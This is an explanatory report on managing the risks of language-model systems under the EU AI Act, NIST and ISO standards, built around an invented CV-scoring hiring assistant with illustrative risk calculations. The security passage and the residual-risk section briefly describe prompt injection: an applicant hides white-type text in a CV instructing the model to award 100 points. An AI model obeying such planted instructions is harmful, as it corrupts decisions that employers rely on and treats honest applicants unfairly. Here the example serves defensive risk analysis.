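# Managing the risks of large language models across their lifecycle: foreseeable misuse, validity, reliability and resilience

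## What is being managed, and what do the terms mean?

Lifecycle risk management is the repeated work of finding, estimating, reducing and re-checking the harms a product can cause, from first design to withdrawal. Engineers did this for machinery and medical devices long before anyone did it for language models, and most of its vocabulary comes from them. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems are to run it as a "continuous, iterative process" throughout the system's life (*Recital 65*, one of the law's explanatory clauses).

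The rest of this report uses an invented example, and all its figures are illustrative. A software company sells an assistant that reads job applications and gives each candidate a score from 0 to 100. The company pays a supplier for access to the assistant's language model, which the company did not train. Employers buy the assistant, and their recruiters use the scores to decide whom to interview.

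### The model and the system around it

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random draw is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. For example, if the next token is the first digit of a candidate's two-digit score, and the model gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "6" a probability of 0.4, the score has a 40% chance of being in the sixties.

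A setting called temperature, $T$, governs how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of drawing it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Halving the temperature squares the odds between two tokens, so the sixties would then come up about three times in ten. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token. This removes the random draw but not quite all of the variation. Processors round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change with the load on the machine, so when two tokens are almost equally probable, either may be picked. The supplier may also have replaced the model between runs.

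The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it. For the hiring assistant, that product includes the written instructions that tell the model what to look for, the job description, the tool that extracts text from a PDF, and the ranked list on the recruiter's screen. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an AI system as a machine-based system whose outputs (predictions, recommendations, decisions) influence real or virtual environments. A score of 74 affects a candidate only because the screen ranks them eleventh and the employer interviews ten. The supplier's model is a general-purpose model, which means it can perform many different tasks and companies can build it into many different systems. The same network might also be used to mark homework, where it could cause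 quite different harms.

*AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, May 2026), a draft European standard, uses the AI Act's names for the parties involved. A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The software company is therefore the provider of the assistant, and the supplier is the provider of the model. A deployer, here the employer, uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. Applicants are neither providers nor deployers, although they would suffer most of the harm.

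The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For example, an assistant's intended purpose might be to rank applicants for office jobs. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A likely case is an employer using the same assistant to choose which existing staff to lay off.

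### From design to retirement

CEN-CENELEC take the life cycle to run from conception to retirement. For a product based on a language model, it has eight stages. In design, the provider decides what the assistant is for and whether a language model suits the job. The data stage covers the text that trains the model and the past applications the provider will use to test the assistant. Training produces the model, and adaptation fits it to the task through further training or written instructions. Integration connects it to the PDF reader, the applicant database and the recruiter's screen. The last three stages are release; operation, which may last years; and retirement, when the provider switches the assistant off and someone has to decide what happens to the stored scores.

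No single company controls every stage. The model supplier does most of the data work and training, and the software company may learn little about either. Stages can also repeat: if the supplier replaces the model in the second year of operation, the software company has to return to testing. A change after release is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. After release, providers carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from use to find out whether they need to correct anything.

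### From hazard to harm

The terms for risk come from Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who write safety standards. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Risk combines the probability that a harm occurs with the severity of that harm.

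A sequence of events usually lies between the hazard and the harm. In a medical example from Agarwal's *ISO 14971 Basic Concepts*, bacteria are the hazard, damage to a device's sterile packaging can expose a patient to them, and any resulting infection is the harm.

These terms need more care when applied to software, because information does not injure anyone by itself. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that writes about medical devices, treats wrong information as one link in a chain of causes, and reports that many companies narrow the word "hazard" for this reason. One definition it has found useful is external behaviour of the device that contributes to harm. On that definition, a score that is wrong for one group of applicants is a hazard, and the unbalanced training data that produced it is a cause. The hazardous situation arises when a recruiter relies on the score, and the harm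 occurs when a suitable applicant loses an interview.

Suppose 100 applications a month come from people with a career break, and the assistant scores 30 of them too low. In half of those cases, the recruiter relies on the score without opening the CV. A third of the applicants rejected this way would otherwise have had an interview. The provider then changes the interface so that recruiters must open a low-scoring applicant's CV before rejecting them, but recruiters click straight through this step one time in ten.

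| Link in the chain | In the hiring assistant | Cases a month | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Score too low for an applicant with a career break | 30 | 30 |
| Hazardous situation | Recruiter relies on that score | 15 | 3 |
| Harm | Suitable applicant loses an interview | 5 | 1 |

The change to the interface is a risk control measure, meaning any step that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. (ISO/IEC call this a "risk reduction measure".) The one interview still lost each month is the residual risk. A provider can also use the chain to find other places to intervene. Better training data would lower the 30. A route of appeal would affect the last row, since an applicant who gets the interview back avoids most of the harm.

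Whether one lost interview a month is acceptable depends on the risk acceptability criteria, the rules that the provider sets in advance for accepting a residual risk. ISO/IEC tie the tolerable level of risk to the current values of society and do not expect anyone to reduce risk to zero. They discourage the word "safe" because the public takes it to mean protection from every hazard, so they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

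Guide 51 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, which leaves out a lost job interview. CEN-CENELEC, following the AI Act, add harm to fundamental rights. Low scores for people who took a career break, for example, could amount to indirect discrimination against women, because such breaks are often for childcare. This is a bigger extension than it looks, because it is much less clear how to grade the severity of an unfair rejection than that of a burn.

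### Valid, reliable, resilient

The NIST framework is a common reference for the qualities a system should have. According to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, the framework is voluntary, was released on 26 January 2023 and is now being revised. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, none of which affects the definitions below.

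In September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The framework keeps its old title, but NIST now lists it on a renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). The new term applies to AI systems regardless of how capable they are, including the hiring assistant.

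NIST borrowed the framework's definitions, which appear in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). The definition of validation comes from ISO 9000:2015, a vocabulary of quality management. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils "the requirements for a specific intended use or application". Verification is a less demanding check that the product meets its specification. If the specification calls for a whole number between 0 and 100 within five seconds, the hiring assistant can pass verification even if its scores are invalid because they have no bearing on who would do the job well. Tests can also be called valid, to the degree that they measure what they claim to measure.

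ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary of trustworthiness, defines reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a stated period and under stated conditions. (NIST's text mistakenly attributes this definition to the standard that defines validation.) The assistant is unreliable if it gives a CV a score of 74 on Monday and 58 when the applicant submits the same file on Tuesday.

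NIST also adapted its definition of resilience from TS 5723. Resilient systems can "withstand unexpected adverse events or unexpected changes in their environment or use", or can maintain their functions through change and "degrade safely and gracefully" when necessary. If an outage at the model supplier stops recruiters from processing any applications, the hiring process is resilient only if they can switch to reading CVs by hand, even if that is slower and leaves a backlog to clear later. NIST applies the term to a system's surroundings as well as to the system itself, which fits this example because the fallback depends on the recruiters.

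A system can have one of these qualities without the others. An assistant that scores applicants only by the length of their CV will give the same CV the same score every time, so it is reliable but not valid. However, "as required" leaves open what the requirement is, and NIST also describes reliability as a goal for overall correctness. If the provider writes "predicts job performance" into the requirements, the assistant fails on reliability too, and the distinction disappears. Keeping the terms distinct requires a convention that reliability concerns whether the system performs consistently under the same conditions, and validity concerns whether that performance is what the use calls for.

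Even then, validity and reliability are not fully separate. If scores vary by 16 points between runs, the average of twenty runs might still track job performance well, but a recruiter sees only one run, and a single score that noisy cannot track anything closely. Resilience is more independent, because the length-counting assistant is resilient if it has a good manual fallback, while an excellent assistant without a fallback is not.

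NIST uses accuracy to mean how close a result is to the true value, and robustness to mean maintaining performance in varied circumstances, such as when CVs are laid out in two columns. Security includes resilience and also covers protection against attack. An applicant tests the assistant's security by hiding an instruction in white type that tells the model to award 100 points.

### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

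The causal chain above belongs to product safety, which counts the people hurt. The first edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC (1990), defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), covered a product's complete life cycle and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, a quarter of a century before the AI Act took up both ideas. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, sets out a full risk management procedure for medical devices, including software. Makers of other products can use it too. The European draft for AI closely resembles it. Both documents require the maker, in nearly the same words, to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but neither sets the acceptable level.

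ISO 31000 comes from a different tradition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and the effect can be good or bad. Organisations manage risk to create and protect value. The UK's product-safety regulator, OPSS, uses "risk" only for bad outcomes and calls a possible benefit an opportunity. An October 2026 draft on technology risk, which NIST announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), is also written from the organisation's point of view. Companies are to express risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them when allocating money.

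In an ISO 31000 register, the employer would record the example's five lost interviews a month as the chance of a discrimination claim, the likely settlement and the bad press, and could offset these with the recruiters' saved hours. Rejected applicants seldom learn how an employer reached its decision, so claims may be rare and the recorded risk small. A product-safety file would record five people losing interviews each month, whether or not anyone sues.

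CEN-CENELEC say their draft is not for managing risks to organisations, and ISO excludes business risk management from ISO 14971. NIST's framework, however, covers risks to individuals, organisations and society together, so a company could follow it in good faith and still spend most of its effort protecting itself.

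## Who has to manage these risks, and from when?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even when their own business is not at risk. Under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this duty applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell into the Union. A hiring-software company in Toronto with a customer in Lyon has the same duties as one in Berlin.

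### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first is under product safety law, if the system is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product, for example software that reads medical scans. The second is under Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in areas such as education, credit, policing and employment.

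The employment entry in Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications and systems that evaluate candidates. The hiring assistant does both. Classification depends on the intended purpose, so the language model inside the assistant makes no difference. If the company used the same model only to answer applicants' questions about the office address, the product would not be on the list. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) also points out that Annex III covers only some of the AI systems in the areas it lists.

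Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only converts CVs to a common format. The software company cannot use this exemption because it excludes any system that profiles people, and predicting someone's performance at work from their personal data is profiling. Providers that rely on the exemption must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), reports that the Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it and only shortened the form.

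Once a system is high-risk, these four articles do most of the work of risk management:

- Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life cycle and takes in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
- Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 72 requires post-market monitoring.
- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities.

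### When the duties start

The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the Official Journal of the European Union published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, including the hiring assistant, now have until 2 December 2027. Systems embedded in regulated products have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The stated reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

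The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, Articles 9 and 15, and the duties of providers and deployers. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, so they have formally applied since August 2026. They probably bind no one yet, because the classification rules have been postponed.

Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the software company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, for example, it can go on selling identical copies after the deadline without meeting those rules. This could reward companies that rush to release products in the autumn of 2027. For products built on language models, though, the exemption may not last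 long. Suppliers retire old models, and a recital of the Act equates a significant change with a substantial modification, so replacing the model could easily end the exemption.

The Omnibus did not reword Articles 9, 15, 26 or 73, but it did change how some of them work:

- **Monitoring plans.** The Commission was going to impose a template for the plan that Article 72 requires. It will now publish guidance with a voluntary one, by 2 September 2027. That is three months before the hiring assistant's deadline.
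- **Cybersecurity.** A system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.
- **Incident reports.** When one company makes both the model and the system, it generally reports to the Commission's AI Office. The hiring assistant's provider would report to a national authority, since its model comes from someone else.
- **Bias checks.** Employers, and not only providers, may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary.

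### What a harmonised standard does

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number. This follows the approach EU product law has used since 1985, in which legislation sets essential requirements and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. The European Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission assesses the result. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the Official Journal.

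The citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Companies can still demonstrate compliance another way. The presumption matters a good deal for the hiring assistant because no outside body has to inspect it before release. The provider assesses its own system, and without a standard it also has to work out what "appropriate" means.

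So far the presumption covers very little. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written for the AI Act, on quality management. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so a company that follows EN 18286 fully still has no presumption that its risk management satisfies Article 9.

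That presumption would have to come from prEN 18228, the draft risk management standard from CEN-CENELEC, which was open for public comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026. If companies are to have the standard before December 2027, the committee has to deal with the comments and finish the text, and the Commission then has to assess it, all within about a year. The standards bodies have already missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, as European Parliament Research notes.

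The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, for Article 17 but rejected it, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. Certification under that standard therefore gives a provider no presumption of conformity. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications", but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

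### The dispute over who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman about how CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations, develop the AI standards. It said that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016 and found an overriding public interest in disclosing them in 2024.

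The Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It said that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Those bodies sell their documents, and the German edition of the risk management draft costs from €173.40. The Commission also pointed out that seven of its officials observe the committee and that anyone can comment during a public enquiry.

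The Commission answered the charge of industry dominance by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This evidence is weak because the Commission has no official statistics, the results are on a platform that requires a login, and "independents" may include the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to know about. The Commission also thought it reasonable for industry to play a central part, since companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users.

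The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which she cannot force it to follow. The German enquiry on the risk management draft had closed two weeks before the decision, so even if the Commission follows her suggestions, any new openness may come too late to affect that standard much.

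### The United States, South Korea and California

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. NIST's framework is voluntary, so it binds the software company only if a customer writes it into a contract. Discrimination law still applies to how an employer uses the scores.

Banks face more scrutiny, because supervisors examine how they manage their models. Regulators issued the main guidance, SR 11-7, in 2011, after banks had relied on badly flawed risk models before the financial crisis. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance covers statistical credit models but excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the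 regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks therefore had no up-to-date guidance for any language models they used.

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) accepts that the old guidance suited language models badly. But it objects that regulators removed the guidance without replacing it, while examiners would still ask banks how they test and challenge these systems.

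In November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners that does cover generative and agentic systems. Its sixteen components range from permitted use to internal audit. Examiners are to look at what would happen if a system failed rather than at how sophisticated it is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Most of the suggested controls are only illustrative, so banks can see what examiners may ask about but still can't tell what answer would be good enough.

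The April guidance uses "AI" and the November framework uses "super intelligence" only because the order on the new term, dated 29 September, came between them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the European approach. It requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" uses, including hiring. Fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said at the outset that it would not impose any for at least a year. California's SB 53 applies to developers of the largest models. The biggest of these companies must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. This requirement does not cover the unfair rejection of a job applicant, because the law defines catastrophic risks as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

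| Instrument | Status | Does it cover the hiring assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| NIST framework | Voluntary; under revision | Only if a company chooses to follow it |
| OCC examiner framework | Supervisory guidance, November 2026 | Only when a supervised bank uses it |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding; took effect 22 January 2026 | Yes, as high-impact AI |
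| California's SB 53 | Binding; took effect 1 January 2026 | No, though it may cover the model supplier |

### How three companies divide the work

Under the AI Act, most duties fall on the provider of the high-risk system, which here is the software company. The company must run the risk management process, write the technical documentation and monitor the assistant after release.

The model supplier has lighter duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, and these have applied since August 2025. They include giving basic documentation to companies that build on the model. (A voluntary Code of Practice offers suppliers one way to show that they comply.)

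Under Article 26, the employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, put trained and competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and report problems to the provider.

None of the three can do its part without information from the others. The software company needs to know the model's weaknesses and to be warned before the model changes. Article 25(4) requires the software company and the model's supplier to have a written agreement covering the information, technical access and other help necessary for the software company to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the article by name and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The companies still have to negotiate what counts as "necessary",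 and a small software firm has little leverage over a large supplier.

Suppose the supplier gives two weeks' notice that it is retiring a model, but the software company's tests for bias take six weeks. The company then has to suspend the product or sell one it has not finished testing, and its own duties still apply. The Act exempts most free, open-source components from the requirement for a written agreement, but it does not exempt general-purpose models, and a company that downloads an open-source model may have no one to negotiate with.

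The employer, in turn, depends on the software company's instructions. If the instructions do not mention that scores are less accurate for people with career breaks, a recruiter has no reason to give a low-scoring applicant a second look.

Employers also have to report back to the provider, because only they can see how recruiters behave. The provider estimated one lost interview a month by assuming that recruiters click straight through the extra step one time in ten. If they actually do so four times in ten, the loss is four interviews a month, but the provider's file will still list one until an employer reports the difference.

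An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. If it sets up a general office chatbot to score applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and takes on all the duties of a provider under Article 25. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's original provider must then support the employer, including by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the original provider has none of these obligations if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may well be enough, and most vendors have good reason to include one. An employer that overlooks it would have a provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to carry them out.

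## How does continuous risk assessment work, step by step?

The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out the four steps of the continuous risk management process that the AI Act requires. First, the provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. Second, it estimates and evaluates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Third, it evaluates further risks found after release. Fourth, it adopts measures to address the risks it has found.

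That leaves most of the method open. The draft standard prEN 18228 breaks the work into smaller steps, but the free sample from CEN-CENELEC contains only the contents list, the scope and the first definitions. To explain how to carry out the steps, this section therefore has to draw on Article 9 itself and on the literature on ISO 14971, the medical-device standard that the draft resembles. *Reported best practices for effective risk management of medical devices* (Luxardo, Tase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed regulators' guidance and a decade of research, and found that ISO 14971 was the only regulatory document to describe a structured process.

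| Step | Clause of the draft | Closest part of Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Set acceptability criteria | 4.4 | 9(5) |
| Write the plan | 4.5 | 9(2) |
| Describe intended purpose and misuse | 6.2.1–6.2.2 | 9(2)(a) and (b) |
| Identify hazards and scenarios | 6.2.3–6.2.4 | 9(2)(a) |
| Estimate the risks | 6.3 | 9(2)(b) |
| Evaluate them against the criteria | 7 | 9(2)(b) |
| Test | 8 | 9(6) to 9(8) |
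| Control the risks | 9.1–9.2 | 9(2)(d), 9(5) |
| Evaluate each residual risk | 9.3–9.4 | 9(5) |
| Evaluate the overall residual risk | 10 | 9(5) |
| Review the process | 11 | 9(2) |
| Collect and act on information from use | 12 | 9(2)(c) |

### Criteria and plan

The provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk before it sees its results, because afterwards it will be tempted to call those results acceptable. In the draft, management sets a policy for the criteria. The draft has one process for setting criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. Separate annexes cover fundamental rights and the objective evidence behind the criteria.

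Suppose the hiring assistant's provider adopts two criteria. First, the assistant may cause at most one wrongful rejection per 1,000 applications. A rejection is wrongful if the employer turns down an applicant without reading their CV and a correct score would have led to an interview. Second, no identifiable group, such as people with a career break, may be wrongly rejected at more than twice the rate of other applicants.

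The plan then sets out who will do which work and when, how they will check that controls work, and how the company will gather information after release. The draft also has a clause on the competence of the people involved, which is a constraint for small companies. One interview study in Luxardo and colleagues' review found that senior staff at medical start-ups largely handled risk identification themselves. For the hiring assistant, the group needs the engineers and at least someone who has worked as a recruiter and someone who knows discrimination law.

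### From purpose to hazards

The provider describes the system's intended purpose before looking for hazards, because whether a feature is hazardous depends on what people use the system for. The provider also has to consider misuse. Read literally, the last of Article 9's four steps requires measures only against the risks of intended use, because it refers only to the first step. Paragraph 5 closes most of this gap, since it covers every risk the provider has "identified and evaluated" under the four steps.

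One practical way to find hazards is to follow an application through the system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers. They divide screening into five stages, and each can go wrong in its own way:

- **Parsing** extracts the text. The PDF reader might skip the second column of a CV and lose five years of experience.
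- **Representation** turns the text into lists of numbers that software can compare. An unusual job title may end up far from the equivalent title in the advertisement.
- **Scoring** compares the applicant with the job. The model might mark down a career break.
- **Shortlisting** ranks the scores. A screen that shows ten names makes a one-point error decisive for whoever comes eleventh.
- **The final decision** belongs to the recruiter, who may trust the ranking too much.

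Software can draft such a list. *GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM prototype in which language models fill in a questionnaire about the planned use, identify risks using existing catalogues and pass the results to a person for correction. The correction matters because a general catalogue probably includes "bias" but not a problem as specific as the two-column CV.

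The provider then writes a scenario for each hazard, describing how it could cause harm and to whom. Luxardo and colleagues point out that the same fault can harm some people more than others: a failing insulin pump is more dangerous for someone newly diagnosed than for an experienced patient with well-controlled diabetes. Similarly, an applicant with four other interviews loses less from a wrong score than one who lives in a town with a single large employer.

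Article 9(3) limits the list to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. This excludes the risk that a manager deliberately turns down older candidates at interview, which no change to the assistant will prevent. Weaknesses in a supplier's model can still be on the list. Even though the software company cannot retrain the model, it can choose another one, change the model's input, or warn employers about a known weakness. Since providing information counts as reducing risk, a provider will struggle to show that a fault it knows about in its own product falls outside Article 9.

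### Estimating and evaluating

The figures that follow are illustrative and separate from the earlier ones for career breaks. Employers using the assistant receive 20,000 applications a year. The assistant gives 2% of them a wrongly low score, meaning one low enough to cost the applicant an interview, and recruiters reject 30% of those applicants unread. The expected number of wrongful rejections is the number of applications multiplied by the two rates:

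$$20{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.30 = 120$$

That is six per 1,000 applications, or six times the limit, so the provider has to act.

The same result can look very different depending on which event the provider chooses to count. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for 40% of today. In the hiring example, any one application has a 0.6% chance of ending in a wrongful rejection, but the chance of at least one wrongful rejection during the year is practically 100%. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation suits them. Fixing the unit in the criteria, as in "per 1,000 applications", leaves companies less room to do this.

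Each number in the calculation needs its own evidence. The 20,000 comes from employers' records. To estimate the 2%, the provider needs past applications with trustworthy correct scores, perhaps from two experienced recruiters who read each CV without seeing the assistant's result. The 30% describes recruiters' behaviour, so the provider cannot measure it by testing the model. Before release, the provider can run a trial with a few employers, though recruiters may be more careful than usual if they know they are being observed. After release, the provider can see from logs which CVs recruiters opened.

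The multiplication also assumes that recruiters treat wrongly low scores like any other low scores. If the assistant tends to misjudge long, unconventional CVs, and recruiters are least willing to read those, the true figure is higher than 120. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists such dependencies between the steps of a scenario as one of the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk.

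The software company can measure its error rate without the supplier's help, but it may not be able to explain the errors or predict whether the next version of the model will repeat them. Punzi and colleagues argue that such gaps make it hard for companies building on someone else's model to gather the evidence they need before and after release.

### Testing against thresholds fixed beforehand

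Article 9 requires the provider to test the system to find the most suitable control measures and to make sure that it performs consistently and meets the legal requirements. The provider must test before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, and may also test in real-world conditions.

Suppose that after its first tests, the provider sets a threshold for the improved assistant. The provider must show with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongly low scores is below 1.5%. It tests the new version on 1,000 applications and finds ten wrongly low scores, a rate of 1%. The assistant does not pass, because with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the provider finds 50 errors in 5,000 applications, the rate is still 1%, but the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.3%, and the assistant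 passes. Without a threshold fixed in advance, the provider could have stopped at the first test and reported 1%.

The choice of metric also matters. In *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, Haimerl and Reich (2025) object to judging diagnostic software by accuracy alone, because a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a false alarm. When they changed the relative weight of the two errors by a factor of ten, the calculated overall risk rose by as much as 196%.

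In hiring, suppose one version of the assistant scores 400 applicants too low and 600 too high, while another scores 500 too low and 300 too high. The second version makes fewer mistakes, 800 against 1,000. But a score that is too high may only take up an hour of the employer's time in an interview. If the provider counts a score that is too low as ten times worse, the first version has a weighted total of 4,600 and the second 5,300, so the less accurate version is the better choice. The factor of ten is a value judgement, so the provider has good reason to write it down before the test.

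### The order of preference among controls

Article 9(5) sets an order for risk controls. The provider first eliminates or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, it then adds protective measures against risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, a paper on radiotherapy software, describes the same order in ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. Design changes come first because they don't rely on someone reading a warning, remembering it and having time to act on it.

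For the hiring assistant, the provider might do the following:

1. **Design.** It removes employment dates from CVs before the model sees them, so that a career break can no longer lower the score, and it repairs the PDF reader. The rate of wrongly low scores falls from 2% to 1%.
2. **Protection.** It disables the "reject" button until the recruiter has opened the CV and scrolled through it. The share of these applicants whom recruiters reject unread falls from 30% to 5%, because a few still scroll without reading.
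3. **Information and training.** It tells employers which kinds of CV the assistant still scores badly, and trains recruiters to check them.

Together, the first two measures bring wrongful rejections down to ten a year:

$$20{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 10$$

The design change alone would leave 60 wrongful rejections a year and the disabled button alone would leave 20, so the second-ranked measure prevents more of them here. The design change is still needed, because if recruiters learn to get round the disabled button and go back to rejecting 30% unread, there would be 60 wrongful rejections a year with the design change and 120 without it.

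Luxardo and colleagues expect device makers to have few difficulties with safe design, which is part of their usual quality management. The hiring assistant's provider is in a harder position because it did not design the model. It can control what goes into the model and what recruiters see, but the supplier controls the model itself, so the provider may have to rely on the weaker kinds of control to deal with the model's faults.

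Controls can also create hazards. Without dates, the model cannot distinguish ten years of experience from one, so it may now underrate older applicants. ISO 14971 requires evidence that each control works and that it has not added or increased other risks. The provider would have to repeat its tests on the new version, with particular attention to applicants with long careers.

### Is ten a year acceptable?

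Ten wrongful rejections in 20,000 applications is half the provider's limit of 20, but the rates behind that figure are estimates. Based on the tests, the rate of wrongly low scores is between 0.8% and 1.3%. Suppose the 5% rate of unread rejections comes from a trial in which recruiters rejected ten of 200 low-scoring applicants unread. That result is compatible with a true rate of about 2.5% to 9%. There would be four wrongful rejections a year if both rates were at the lower end of their ranges, and 23, which is over the limit, if both were at the upper end. Most of the uncertainty comes from the trial, so observing more recruiters would narrow this range more than scoring more CVs would.

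The total also doesn't show who the ten people are. If eight of them had career breaks, and such applicants make up a tenth of all applicants, their rate is one in 250, compared with one in 9,000 for everyone else. The assistant meets the first criterion but fails the second by a wide margin.

The calculation also leaves out some rejections. With the controls in place, recruiters read the CVs of 190 of the 200 applicants with wrongly low scores, but they have already seen the score. If it sways them in one case in ten, another 19 suitable people lose an interview. Under the provider's definition, these are not wrongful rejections because someone read the CVs.

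The overall residual risk covers all hazards together. The risk of leaking applicant data and the risk of hidden text in a CV tricking the model may each be acceptable separately, but one applicant can suffer from several faults at once. Luxardo and colleagues found little explicit guidance on evaluating residual risk, even for medical devices. The harms also have no common unit, so the provider cannot simply add them up.

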